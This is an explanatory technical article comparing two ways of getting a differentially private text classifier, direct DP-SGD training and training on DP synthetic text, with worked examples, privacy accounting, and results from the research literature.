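# Training Text Classifiers on Differentially Private Synthetic Data or Directly with DP-SGD

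## Two ways to obtain a private text classifier

A text classifier is a model that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "complaint" or "not a complaint". Organisations train classifiers on texts that people have labelled, and those texts often contain details their writers never meant to publish. Models can memorise parts of their training data, and researchers have shown that outsiders can sometimes extract those parts. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that limits this risk by capping how much any one record can influence what the organisation releases.

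An organisation with sensitive labelled text can obtain a classifier with this guarantee in two ways. It can use direct DP training, which trains the classifier on the real records with DP-SGD, a training algorithm that adds random noise. Or it can generate artificial labelled texts under DP, called a DP synthetic corpus, and train the classifier on them with ordinary methods.

### From customer messages to a complaint classifier

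A software company might hold a million labelled customer messages and want a model that picks out complaints. In *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy*, Yue, Inan and colleagues (2022) worked with a similar collection of one million pieces of customer feedback on Microsoft products. They point out that such feedback usually contains no direct identifiers, but a reader could still identify the writer by matching a job title, an employer or a location against public information.

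Both routes normally start from a language model that has been pre-trained, meaning it has already been trained on a very large body of public text. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a task with several more passes over a smaller dataset. Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model, whereas LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to the model's layers. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA at rank 8 trains two thin matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together hold only 65,536 numbers and whose product has the same shape as the original matrix. *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text* (Kurakin, Ponomareva and colleagues, 2023) used an 8-billion-parameter model, for which rank-8 LoRA meant training about 20 million parameters.

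In direct DP training, the company fine-tunes a pre-trained model on the real messages with DP-SGD, which limits each message's influence on the model and adds noise. The pre-trained model might be BERT, a small model that researchers often use for classification. This produces one classifier, which the company can deploy or publish, and the privacy guarantee covers both the model and its predictions. To train a second model later, such as one that sorts messages by product, the company has to use the real messages again, which weakens the overall privacy guarantee.

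For the synthetic route, the company usually uses DP-SGD to fine-tune a generator, the language model that will write the artificial messages. It puts the label in front of each real message so that the generator learns which kind of text goes with which label. It then gives the generator a label, samples a message, and repeats until the corpus is large enough. The company can train the downstream classifier on this corpus without adding noise. Kurakin and colleagues also sample a synthetic validation set, so that the company can choose the classifier's settings without using real messages. After the generator is fine-tuned, only the final accuracy test uses real messages.

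This second procedure lets the company release a dataset from which anyone can train any model. *Differentially Private Language Models for Secure Data Sharing* (Mattern, Jin and colleagues, 2022) describes a firm that wants outside consultants to help it analyse customer emails and gives them a private "twin" of the emails instead of the originals. The consultants can read the twin, correct its labels and try whatever models they like. With direct DP training, engineers cannot look at the sensitive records to debug, filter or label them, according to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The company can also delete the generator once the synthetic corpus exists, and nobody can then attack the generator with crafted prompts.

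### The definition of differential privacy

A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the process that turns records into a release, either by training the classifier directly with DP or by producing the synthetic corpus. D is the company's set of messages, and D′ is the same set with one message missing. S is any outcome an observer might look for, such as "the corpus contains this phone number". Pr is the probability of that outcome over the randomness in M. Since D and D′ can swap places, the inequality holds in both directions.

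The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities to at most e^ε, ignoring δ. For example, an outcome might have a 1 in 1,000 chance when a certain customer's message is absent. With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so including the message can raise the chance to at most about 2.7 in 1,000. With ε = 4, the limit is about 55 in 1,000. With ε = 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000, which would put the limit above 100 per cent, so the formula does not limit how likely this outcome can become.

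Ponomareva and colleagues nevertheless call values of ε below ten reasonable and values under one strong. Yue and colleagues chose ε = 4 and cite a release of US population data at 13.64. One argument for such values is that differential privacy protects a record even against an attacker who already knows every other record in the dataset, and real attackers rarely know that much. But this argument depends on which attacks are likely, and the formal guarantee alone is weak at ε = 8.

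δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. A procedure that published one randomly chosen message out of a million, word for word, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ of about one in a million, so researchers keep δ below 1/N, where N is the number of records. Yue and colleagues set it to 1/(N log N), or roughly 7 in 100 million for a million messages.

Neighbouring datasets differ in exactly one record, but definitions of that difference vary. Many authors add or remove a record. Others replace one record with another, which is a removal plus an addition, so the guarantee is about twice as strong at the same ε. The same ε = 4 may therefore mean different levels of protection in two papers.

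The privacy unit, which defines what counts as one record, matters more. Suppose a customer has written ten messages and quoted the same account number in each. If the unit is a single message, D′ still contains nine copies of the number, and the guarantee for it is much weaker than the stated ε suggests. If the unit is the user, D′ contains none of the ten messages. By a rule called group privacy, someone with two accounts in a system that protects each account at ε = 1 has an effective ε of about 2. If each message is protected at ε = 1, the customer with ten messages could likewise have an effective ε of 10.

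Ponomareva and colleagues recommend units of privacy at least as large as a user wherever possible. Larger units mean there are fewer of them, and private fine-tuning of a large language model typically needs tens of thousands. A group of hospitals that each wanted their whole patient list protected as one unit would have far too few. Yue and colleagues and Kurakin and colleagues protect single texts, so their ε values do not describe the protection a company's customers would get if they write often. The US standards agency NIST describes DP as relatively mature but lacking standards, and it has published guidelines to help organisations judge vendors' claims about it.

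Both routes use central DP, in which the company already holds the raw messages and adds noise to the process as a whole. Local DP adds noise to each text separately, before anyone collects it. This requires far more noise, and Mattern and colleagues note that the resulting text is often incoherent.

### Post-processing and composition

Under the post-processing rule, anything computed from a DP output without going back to the real data keeps the same guarantee. If the company produces its synthetic corpus at ε = 4 and then trains a complaint classifier, a product classifier and twenty others on it, the whole collection is still private at ε = 4. Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026), in *ACTG-ARL*, describe this as a one-time privacy cost.

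The condition about not going back to the real data is easy to overlook. Yue and colleagues generated synthetic texts with exactly the same proportions of each category as the real dataset, and they acknowledge that those proportions are information about the private records. The company could add noise to the counts with little downside, but Yue and colleagues skipped that step for simplicity.

Composition covers the case where several DP procedures use the same data. If the company trains its complaint classifier and then its product classifier directly on the same messages, each at ε = 4, the simplest bound adds the two values and gives ε = 8. The δ values also add. More careful accounting gives a lower total when there are many steps, but each further model still uses some of the privacy budget. If the procedures instead run on separate groups of records, such as one model trained on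 European customers and another on American customers, the overall guarantee is the weaker of the two, and the losses do not add.

### Synthetic text without differential privacy

Text written by a model can still disclose private information. In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) give the example of a synthetic email in which a man tells a friend his new phone number. The email harms nobody if the number is made up, but if it belongs to a real person whose message was in the source data, the synthetic corpus may have disclosed it.

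In the definition, let S be the set of all corpora that contain this number. Suppose the number appears half the time when the customer's message is in the training data and once in a billion times when it is not. Ignoring δ, differential privacy allows this gap only if ε is about 20 or more, while ordinary fine-tuning sets no limit on it.

To test whether synthetic text can leak private details, Yue and colleagues planted five invented reviews, each containing a detail such as a street address, among 1.9 million real ones. When each planted review was repeated 100 times, four of the five appeared word for word in the synthetic text after fine-tuning without DP, compared with none after fine-tuning with DP at ε = 4. At one or ten repetitions, none appeared even without DP, so verbatim copying seems to require many repetitions. But the model fine-tuned without DP had still learned the details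 after ten repetitions, since it ranked the true detail as the most likely among 10,000 similar candidates.

Leaks can also be too faint for a reader to notice. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B without DP on film reviews and on news articles. They then tried to tell from the synthetic text alone whether a given record had been in the training data, a test known as membership inference. One of their methods fits a simple word-sequence model to the synthetic text and calculates the record's probability under that model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their attacks scored 0.71 for the film reviews and 0.66 for the news. The researchers had planted the target records in the training data and repeated them, so an average customer's message would probably be harder to detect.

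A simple count of matches overstates leakage because some matches are coincidental. In a finance dataset, Amin and colleagues found 763 matches between personal details in the synthetic text and details in real records, but 271 of them were coincidences of a kind that would have occurred even if the generator had not used the person's data. Finding no matches, however, doesn't guarantee that the corpus will withstand other attacks.

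### Why the synthetic route is formally more demanding

The privacy guarantee from direct DP training covers only the model being trained, while the guarantee for a DP synthetic corpus extends to any model later trained on it. Ponomareva and colleagues accordingly rank protecting the data as the strongest form of protection, followed by protecting a single model, and then protecting only a model's predictions.

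Kurakin and colleagues conclude that one should expect a classifier trained on DP synthetic data to do *at most* as well as one trained on the real data with DP. Generating a corpus with DP and then training a classifier on it is itself a way of training a classifier with DP, so the best possible DP method for that classifier cannot do worse at the same ε and δ. It may well do better, because it only has to learn the difference between complaints and other messages, while the synthetic corpus has to preserve topics, vocabulary and much else for uses that nobody has specified.

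This argument is sound, but it concerns the best possible method, and nobody has shown that training a BERT-sized classifier with DP-SGD is that method. The generator has also been pre-trained on a great deal of public text, which, as Kurakin and colleagues note, makes the harder problem less daunting. All three early experimental papers (Yue et al., Mattern et al. and Kurakin et al.) report that classifiers trained on synthetic text match or beat those trained directly with DP in at least some comparisons.

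### Origins of the synthetic route

Rishi Bommasani, Steven Wu and Xanda Schofield proposed the idea in 2019 in *Towards private synthetic text generation*, a paper for a workshop without formal proceedings at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (NeurIPS, 2019). According to Kurakin and colleagues, the paper suggested fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 with DP, using single words as the privacy unit, but did not implement or evaluate any method.

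Two groups produced working results in October 2022. Yue and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on the 1.9 million business reviews and applied the largest to the Microsoft feedback. Mattern and colleagues used far less data, between 25 and 5,000 reviews, and added a penalty to the training objective for text that fitted the wrong label.

The following year, Kurakin and colleagues found that some of the benchmark texts treated as private in this early work were already in GPT-2's public pre-training data, a problem known as contamination. DP fine-tuning cannot protect a text that the model already saw during pre-training without DP. To avoid this problem, they removed the overlapping passages from a public dataset and pre-trained their own model on what remained. With this model, they found that LoRA gave better synthetic text than full fine-tuning when both used DP.

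The practical guide by Ponomareva and colleagues first appeared in December 2025 and was published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in July 2026. Its 102 pages cover tables and images as well as text. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked on private synthetic tables for about two decades, but the guide describes private text generation as nascent. It also reports that experts disagree about how far to trust DP synthetic data of any kind.

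## Training the classifier directly with DP-SGD

A finding that synthetic data beats direct DP training means little if the researchers trained the direct classifier badly, which is easy to do with DP-SGD. Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) found in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* that DP-SGD's results can range from little better than an untrained model to near the best published, depending on settings such as batch size and learning rate.

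### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training repeats a short loop. The computer takes a batch of labelled messages and measures the classifier's error on them, known as the loss. It then calculates the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how a small change in each trained parameter would change the loss, and moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) set out a private version of this loop, DP-SGD. One step goes as follows:

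1. Sample a batch. Each of the N records enters with probability q = B/N, so B is the average batch size.
2. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length (norm) C, by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖).
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
6. Divide by B.
7. Update the parameters with the result.

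In symbols, the noisy gradient is

ḡ = (1/B) · ( Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + z ), where z ~ N(0, σ²C²I)

With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 is scaled down to length 1, and one of length 0.3 is unchanged. Non-private training sometimes uses clipping too, but clipping the average gradient is usually enough there. DP-SGD has to clip each record's gradient separately because the privacy guarantee limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. After clipping, removing one customer's message changes the sum of the gradients by at most C, and noise proportional to C can hide a change of that size. The noise multiplier σ sets the ratio of the noise to C.

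Most work on text uses DP-Adam, which passes the same noisy gradient to Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. The privacy guarantee does not change because of the post-processing rule.

### From noise to ε

Every step uses some of the privacy budget. A program called a privacy accountant computes the total, ε, from the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q, the number of steps T and the chosen δ. In practice, researchers fix ε first and use the program to solve for σ. Neither the clipping norm C nor the number of parameters affects ε, because the noise scales with C and is added to every parameter's gradient.

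Within a limited range, the relationship is roughly

ε ≈ constant · q · √(T · log(1/δ)) / σ

This follows from a lemma in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) for training on one random record at a time. The sampling rate matters because a record influences a step only if it is in that step's batch. For the same ε, the company needs twice the noise if it trains for four times as many steps, and half the noise if it collects twice as many messages but keeps the batch size and number of steps the same.

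In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) trained for 20 epochs (passes over the data) with batches of 2,000. On SST-2, a set of about 67,000 labelled sentences from film reviews, a privacy budget of ε = 1 required a noise multiplier of σ = 3.63. The same budget required only σ = 1.88 on MNLI, which has about 392,000 sentence pairs and asks whether one sentence follows from the other. Relaxing the budget to ε = 3 lowered σ to 1.52 on SST-2 and 0.91 on MNLI.

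The choice of accountant also changes the reported ε. Li and colleagues recalculated ε with a more exact method for classifiers they had labelled ε = 3 and got values between 2.41 and 2.75. Yu and colleagues used the same noise multipliers as an earlier paper but reported ε = 6.7 instead of 8, mainly because of newer accounting. Small differences in ε between older and newer papers may therefore come from the accounting rather than the training.

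### The size of the noise

After the division by B, the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of σC/B. With d trained parameters, the whole noise vector is about √d times as long, or σC√d/B. BERT has about 110 million parameters, so if the company trains all of them with σ = 1, C = 1 and B = 1,024, the noise has a length of about 10. The signal is the average of the clipped gradients, and its length is at most 1 because no clipped gradient is longer than that. It is usually much shorter, because the gradients from different messages point in different directions.

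The table repeats the calculation for other choices. RoBERTa is a later variant of BERT. Its base version has 125 million parameters and its large version has 355 million.

| What the company trains | Trained parameters | Length of the noise (signal at most 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All of RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 18 |
| All of BERT | 110 million | 10 |
| LoRA at rank 16 on RoBERTa-base | 1.2 million | 1.1 |
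| A last layer for two labels on BERT | 1,538 | 0.04 |

RoBERTa-large has done better than RoBERTa-base under DP-SGD, although this kind of calculation predicts the opposite. For years researchers took such calculations as the reason DP-SGD would fail on large models. When Li and colleagues fully fine-tuned both models at ε = 3, accuracy on MNLI was 82.5 per cent for the base model and 85.5 per cent for the large one. Yu and colleagues found that the loss from privacy also shrank with size. At ε = 6.7, their private LoRA models scored 4.1 points below non-private training with RoBERTa-base and 2.4 points below it with RoBERTa-large.

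### Why training still works

The length of the noise vector overstates how much the noise interferes with training, because the noise is spread evenly over 110 million directions. Along any single direction, its standard deviation is σC/B, or about 0.001. If the average clipped gradient has a length of 0.1, the signal along the gradient's direction is about 100 times that standard deviation. The noise is also drawn afresh at each step, so it partly cancels out over many steps, while useful gradient directions tend to persist.

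The remaining damage comes from noise in all the other directions. *DP-SelFT* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on how much the loss can rise in one step, which includes a term that grows with the number of trained parameters. But the limit assumes that the loss could curve as sharply in every direction as it does in the worst one. If the loss hardly changes in most directions, noise there does little harm.

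Li, Liu and colleagues give evidence that fine-tuning is close to this favourable case. They found that a few principal components account for most of the gradients of language models during fine-tuning. They also proved that, when gradients are small outside some set of k directions, the error of DP-SGD grows with √k/(εN) plus a remainder for the gradients outside those directions. If the remainder falls fast enough as k grows, the bound does not depend on the total number of parameters. The proof covers convex losses, where training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The loss of a full neural network is not convex, so they call the result a possible explanation.

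Noise still slows training. Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning*, trained RoBERTa-base on SST-2 with clipping alone and then with clipping and noise. With C = 10, both versions reached a similar loss, but the noisy one took considerably longer. Stopping private training after the number of steps that suits ordinary training will therefore give an accuracy that is too low.

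Large batches help because DP-SGD adds noise once per batch, however many records the batch holds. A larger batch also raises the sampling rate, which requires a larger σ for the same privacy guarantee, but at a fixed number of steps σ grows more slowly than the batch size, so the noise in the averaged gradient falls. In *Subsampling is not Magic*, Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024) split the randomness of the gradient into the part due to the added noise and the part due to the random choice of records. They proved that, as the number of steps goes to infinity, the effective contribution of the noise stops depending on batch size, while the contribution of the random choice keeps falling as batches grow. With fewer steps, large batches have an even greater advantage.

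This assumes unlimited computing. With a fixed number of epochs, doubling the batch size halves the number of updates. Three epochs over a million messages allow about 2,900 updates with batches of 1,024, but only 30 with batches of 100,000. In *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that moderate batches can beat very large ones when the number of epochs is fixed, especially at low ε. They measure the accumulated noise as σ√T and recommend the smallest batch size that brings it close to its minimum, provided that enough steps remain for the model to learn. Most of their experiments used images.

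### What a fair baseline needs

Training a classifier directly with DP-SGD requires a pre-trained model and training choices that suit DP. The two 2021 papers show how much these choices matter. Yu and colleagues, who used half precision to save time, first reported that full fine-tuning with DP-SGD performed very poorly. Li and colleagues, working concurrently, obtained far better results by using full numerical precision and scaling the batch size to the dataset. They traced a similarly poor baseline in an earlier paper to a bug in its half-precision training. Yu and colleagues then added the better figures to their paper and reran LoRA in the same way. All the private figures below are for RoBERTa-base at an ε of about 7. QQP involves judging whether two questions are duplicates, and QNLI whether a sentence answers a question. All four tasks come from GLUE, a standard collection of language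 tests.

| Training method | MNLI | SST-2 | QQP | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning with DP, half precision, one batch size | 53.1 | 82.6 | 74.4 | 63.9 |
| Full fine-tuning with DP, full precision, scaled batches | 83.2 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 84.8 |
| LoRA with DP, full precision, scaled batches | 84.5 | 92.7 | 87.1 | 88.3 |
| Full fine-tuning without DP | 87.6 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 92.8 |

On MNLI, the second row scores 30 points higher than the first without any new algorithm. A paper that compared another method with the first row could have claimed a large advantage for that method.

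The remaining gap on SST-2 in the second row comes largely from how the classifier produces its labels. The usual method adds a randomly initialised layer to the pre-trained model and trains that layer entirely on noisy gradients. Li and colleagues instead appended "It is" and a blank to each review and compared the probabilities of "awesome" and "terrible" as the missing word. The model had already been trained to fill in blanks during pre-training. At ε = 3, this raised the accuracy of RoBERTa-base on SST-2 from 86.1 to 91.9 per cent.

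The two groups disagree on whether training fewer parameters helps. Yu and colleagues found that LoRA and similar methods scored about three points higher on average than full fine-tuning. Li and colleagues argue that full fine-tuning works just as well when done properly. Their fill-in-the-blank models, which don't add a new output layer, come within about 1.3 points of LoRA on each of the four tasks with RoBERTa-base. Removing that layer therefore seems to eliminate much of LoRA's advantage. LoRA is still the safer default. With RoBERTa-large it produced the best figures in either paper: 89.0 per cent on MNLI, 95.3 on SST-2, 88.4 on QQP and 92.4 on QNLI. The average of 91.3 is about two points below non-private training.

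The clipping norm and the learning rate also need tuning, and the advice on clipping conflicts. Li and colleagues got their best results with C = 0.1, which clips nearly every gradient, while Yu and colleagues used C = 10. Rehn and colleagues suggest that no single value works everywhere because difficult examples produce larger gradients. A small C shrinks these gradients more than those of easy examples, so the model neglects difficult classes. Lower ε, a weaker pre-trained model or a harder task all make this worse and favour a larger C. Rehn and colleagues advise tuning the clipping norm, batch size and learning rate together for each task. Tuning may matter less on an easy task. When Yu and colleagues varied C from 0.1 to 10 and the batch size from 200 to 4,000 for LoRA on SST-2, the best and worst results differed by only two points.

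Some settings that look minor can matter in the same way as the learning rate. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) raised the factor that multiplies the LoRA matrices from 32 to 512 in a private set-up for writing articles. This strengthens the effect of the trained weights without increasing the noise on the gradients.

Trying many settings on the private records uses privacy budget. Li and colleagues largely avoided this by tuning on one text-generation task and reusing those settings for classification. They kept the sampling rate, rather than the batch size, constant across most of the classification datasets. Their results may therefore understate how well direct training can perform with settings chosen for each task.

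### Training only the last layer

The company could also leave the pre-trained model unchanged. It would run each message through the model once, store the resulting list of numbers (an embedding), and use DP-SGD to train a single linear layer on the embeddings. For BERT and two labels, that layer has about 1,500 parameters, and the noise is tiny. The loss is also convex, so the theory of Li, Liu and colleagues applies directly. Their bound for linear models depends on the number of independent directions in the data, which is at most 768 for BERT embeddings.

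The drawback is that the classifier can only use distinctions already captured by the public model. These may be enough to separate complaints from praise, but are less likely to be enough for categories peculiar to one company. The evidence on training only a small part of a language model with DP is indirect and mostly discouraging. Li and colleagues trained only the top two blocks of GPT-2 to write text from tables. The model scored 68.7 without DP and 46.4 at ε = 8 on a measure of overlap with reference texts, while full fine-tuning scored 71.4 and 66.4. Sha and colleagues trained selected layers of RoBERTa on MNLI and got extremely low accuracy when they trained fewer than nine. Neither experiment tested a linear layer on fixed embeddings, which takes little enough compute to be worth running as a check.

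*Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) takes the opposite approach for models that many parties train together without pooling their data. The researchers froze the output layer, partly because they considered its few parameters vulnerable to noise, and trained LoRA matrices in the rest of the model.

### Using a larger language model as the classifier

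BERT and RoBERTa read a whole text at once and are designed for tasks like classification. Generative models such as GPT predict the next word, but they can classify if the company adds an output layer for the labels or has the model write the label as a word. The results from 2021 suggest that larger models should tolerate the noise better, but a generative model the same size as BERT or RoBERTa doesn't have that advantage. Sha and colleagues compared RoBERTa-large with OPT-350M, a generative model with about as many parameters. At ε = 5, using the best method for each model, RoBERTa-large averaged 76.2 per cent over four tasks and OPT-350M averaged 67.3 per cent.

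There is little evidence on how well much larger models perform as private classifiers. Dadsetan and Rudzicz privately fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models of up to four billion parameters, but only to generate text.

A large model may not need the private records. If the company instead describes the task in a prompt, it uses no privacy budget. In 2021 Yu and colleagues noted that this gave perfect privacy but low accuracy, and expected that future models might narrow the gap. Newer models have done so on familiar tasks. *ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern models nearly solve many of the field's classification benchmarks without any further training, including sentiment in film reviews. Results for direct training on such a task should therefore include the same model's accuracy before DP-SGD training, because a private classifier with 95 per cent accuracy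 may have learned almost nothing from the private records.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Top scores on the standard tasks have changed little since 2021. Dadsetan and Rudzicz describe accuracy on GLUE at a fixed privacy level as largely saturated and try to reach the same accuracy in fewer training steps. Noise disturbs the simple structure of the gradient matrices, and their method partly restores that structure after each step. This uses no privacy budget and adds less than 1 per cent to the training time.

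In other recent work, Sha and colleagues tested harder conditions by giving each classifier only 1,024 private records. Their method first uses ε = 0.3 of the privacy budget to generate a small DP synthetic dataset, then uses that dataset to test which layers of the model tolerate noise best. It trains those layers on the real records with the rest of the budget. The table shows the highest accuracy among their variants with RoBERTa-large. SST-5 is a version of the film-review task with five grades of sentiment.

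| Total ε | MNLI | QQP | SST-2 | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.0 | 78.6 | 94.2 | 48.3 |
| 5 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 94.2 | 51.4 |
| 10 | 82.2 | 79.6 | 94.4 | 51.6 |

At ε = 1, the result on SST-2 is higher than the 93.1 per cent that Yu and colleagues reached with 67,000 records. This probably owes more to the 300 steps of fine-tuning without DP before the private stage, and to what the pre-trained model already encodes about sentiment, than to more efficient private training. On MNLI, a harder task, the result is nearly ten points below the 86.8 per cent that Yu and colleagues obtained at ε = 1 with the full dataset. For a company with hundreds of thousands of labelled messages, their 2021 figures remain the better guide to what direct training can achieve.

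### Signs of a weak baseline

A small batch is the easiest warning sign to spot. With σ = C = 1, full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large has a noise length of about 18 at a batch size of 1,024 and about 294 at a batch size of 64. Sha and colleagues used batches of 64, a clipping norm of 1 and 1,000 steps for every method. Under these settings, LoRA on OPT-350M scored 36.1 per cent on MNLI at ε = 5, while full fine-tuning scored 47.5. Guessing among the three labels would give about 33. Yu and colleagues found the reverse with large batches, and Sha and colleagues' result probably reflects the settings more than any general weakness of LoRA.

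Comparing methods under the same settings favours whichever method those settings suit. Rehn and colleagues report that researchers commonly tune only the learning rate and fix the batch size and clipping norm to save compute. They found that accuracy suffers most when the same values are used for both loose and tight privacy, or for both short and long training. Settings from ordinary fine-tuning are worse still, since they usually combine small batches with a small learning rate and stop after a few epochs.

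Accuracy that barely changes with ε is another sign that something other than noise is limiting accuracy. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, RoBERTa-base with a new output layer scored 86.1 per cent on SST-2 at ε = 3 and 85.9 per cent at ε = 8, while switching to the fill-in-the-blank format added almost six points. A run with clipping but no noise, like the one by Dadsetan and Rudzicz, can help separate the effects of clipping and noise.

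The size of the private dataset also matters, because fewer records mean a higher sampling rate and more noise for the same ε. Mattern and colleagues trained their direct BERT classifier on only 3,000 to 5,000 real reviews, and they describe their settings as educated guesses rather than the result of an extensive search. Their result in favour of synthetic data may hold for a company with a few thousand messages and little time for tuning, but it is weak evidence about a company with a million messages.

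## Generating the corpus with a privately fine-tuned language model

A generator learns to write a message that fits a given label, which is the reverse of a classifier's task. DP-SGD can protect its training in the same way as a classifier's. According to Hu and colleagues, private fine-tuning has been the dominant approach to DP synthetic text since Yue and colleagues introduced their version.

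### One message through the procedure

The company goes through five steps:

1. Write each real message's label in front of it as a short prefix.
2. Fine-tune a publicly pre-trained language model on the prefixed messages with DP-SGD.
3. Draw a label, either from noisy counts of the real labels or in proportions fixed in advance.
4. Give the fine-tuned model the prefix for that label and sample a text.
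5. Store the text with its label, and return to step 3 until the corpus is large enough.

Suppose a customer wrote "The new calendar keeps deleting my appointments and support never replies", and someone labelled it as a complaint about the calendar. Yue and colleagues put prefixes such as "Business Type: Bar | Review Stars: 5.0" in front of their reviews. In the same style, the company would write "Type: complaint | Product: calendar" and then the message. The model splits this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. For a text x with tokens x₁ to xₙ and a prefix c, it learns

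P(x | c) = P(x₁ | c) · P(x₂ | x₁, c) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. DP-SGD works here as it does for a classifier. Over 2,000 steps with batches of 4,096 messages, a message from a set of one million would enter about eight batches.

After training, the company draws "complaint" and "calendar", gives them to the model as a prefix, and might get "Reminders stopped working after the last update. Please fix this." It stores this text as a complaint about the calendar. Yue and colleagues point out that even the company cannot link a synthetic text to a particular customer, as it could if it had made each one by rewriting a customer's message.

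When sampling, the company usually excludes unlikely tokens. Yue and colleagues kept only the 50 most likely tokens at each position, then narrowed these to the most likely ones that together had 90 per cent of the probability. Excluding unlikely tokens keeps the text fluent but makes it less varied.

One generator produces text for every label. Mattern and colleagues note that training a separate model for each combination of labels would take far more memory, since the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Each model would also train on fewer records, which means more noise at the same ε.

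Mattern and colleagues word their prefixes as instructions, such as "Write a positive review about a book:", so that the model can use what it learned in pre-training. A BERT classifier trained on their synthetic corpus reached 82.8 per cent accuracy, although the generator was fine-tuned on only 25 real film reviews at ε = 3. A generator can learn very little from 25 reviews through DP-SGD, so most of that accuracy must come from pre-training. GPT-2 had probably seen some of these reviews already.

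### Releasing the label proportions

If 30 per cent of the real messages are complaints, the company will probably want the same share in the corpus. That share is computed from private data, but Yue and colleagues did not account for it in their ε. To account for it, the company can count the messages in each class and add Gaussian noise to every count.

Adding or removing one message changes one count by 1. For a million messages and a δ of 7 in 100 million, noise with a standard deviation of 10 gives an ε of about 0.45, and a standard deviation of 100 gives about 0.04. The table shows the size of the noise relative to the true count.

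| Class | Real messages | Noise of 10 (ε ≈ 0.45) | Noise of 100 (ε ≈ 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 300,000 | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| Billing disputes | 3,000 | 0.3% | 3% |
| Legal threats | 30 | 33% | 333% |

Even the larger noise makes no practical difference to the count for complaints, but it makes the count for legal threats negative about 38 per cent of the time.

The counts add less to the total privacy budget than these ε values suggest when they are combined with fine-tuning. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs*, released topic counts with added noise of standard deviation 10, then fine-tuned a generator on about 75,000 medical abstracts. To stay within a total of ε = 4, they had to raise the noise multiplier for fine-tuning from 3.01 to 3.03. At ε = 1, they had to raise it from 10.3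 to 11.33, so the counts matter more when the budget is small.

The company can avoid this by fixing the class proportions in advance, for example by generating the same number of examples for each class. The classifier then learns from a corpus in which legal threats are as common as complaints, which may not suit its purpose.

### Text that does not fit its label

A generator sometimes writes praise when given the prefix for a complaint. The company stores that text as a complaint, so the classifier learns from a wrong label.

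A rough calculation suggests why DP makes the model more likely to ignore the label prefix. If half the messages are complaints, knowing the label can lower the total loss on a message by at most log 2, about 0.69, on average. A 100-token message with an average loss of 3 per token has a total loss of 300. The model can therefore reduce its loss much more by learning how customers write than by following the prefix. The label's part of the gradient is small, and clipping and noise can easily hide it.

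**The mismatch loss.** Mattern and colleagues observe that the ordinary loss rewards the model for predicting a text after the right prompt, but does not penalise it for finding the same text just as likely after a wrong one. They add a term that does:

L = NLL(right prompt + text) − (λ / W) · Σ NLL(wrong prompt + text)

NLL is the negative log-likelihood, which is the ordinary loss. The sum runs over the W wrong prompts, and λ is 0.2. With two labels there is one wrong prompt, and the formula can be rearranged as

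L = 0.8 · NLL(right) + 0.2 · [NLL(right) − NLL(wrong)]

If the model ignores the prompt, the bracketed term is close to zero. It becomes negative only if the model treats the two prompts differently. The term has no lower limit, so a large λ could reward the model for making texts extremely unlikely after the wrong prompt instead of learning to write well.

Each wrong prompt also requires another pass through the model. One attribute of the Microsoft feedback has 45 classes, so each message would need 44 extra passes. Mattern and colleagues suggest sampling a few wrong labels when there are many classes. Their output still contained mismatched texts, but very few. Ochs and Habernal (2024), in *Private Synthetic Text Generation with Diffusion Models*, reimplemented much of the method but left out this loss because it improved classifier accuracy too little to justify the extra time and memory.

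In 2022, Putta, Steele and Ferrara proposed another remedy, adding a discriminator to the generator. As Kurakin and colleagues describe it, the discriminator is a second output that tries to predict a text's label from the generator's internal representation of the text. Training it along with the generator pushes texts with different labels further apart. On AG News, a collection of news articles in four topics, a classifier trained on the resulting corpus reached 86.7 per cent at ε = 3. Kurakin and colleagues reached 89.6 per cent without a discriminator, but their generator had 8 billion parameters, while Putta and colleagues used a small version of GPT-2, so the comparison is weak evidence about the discriminator's effect.

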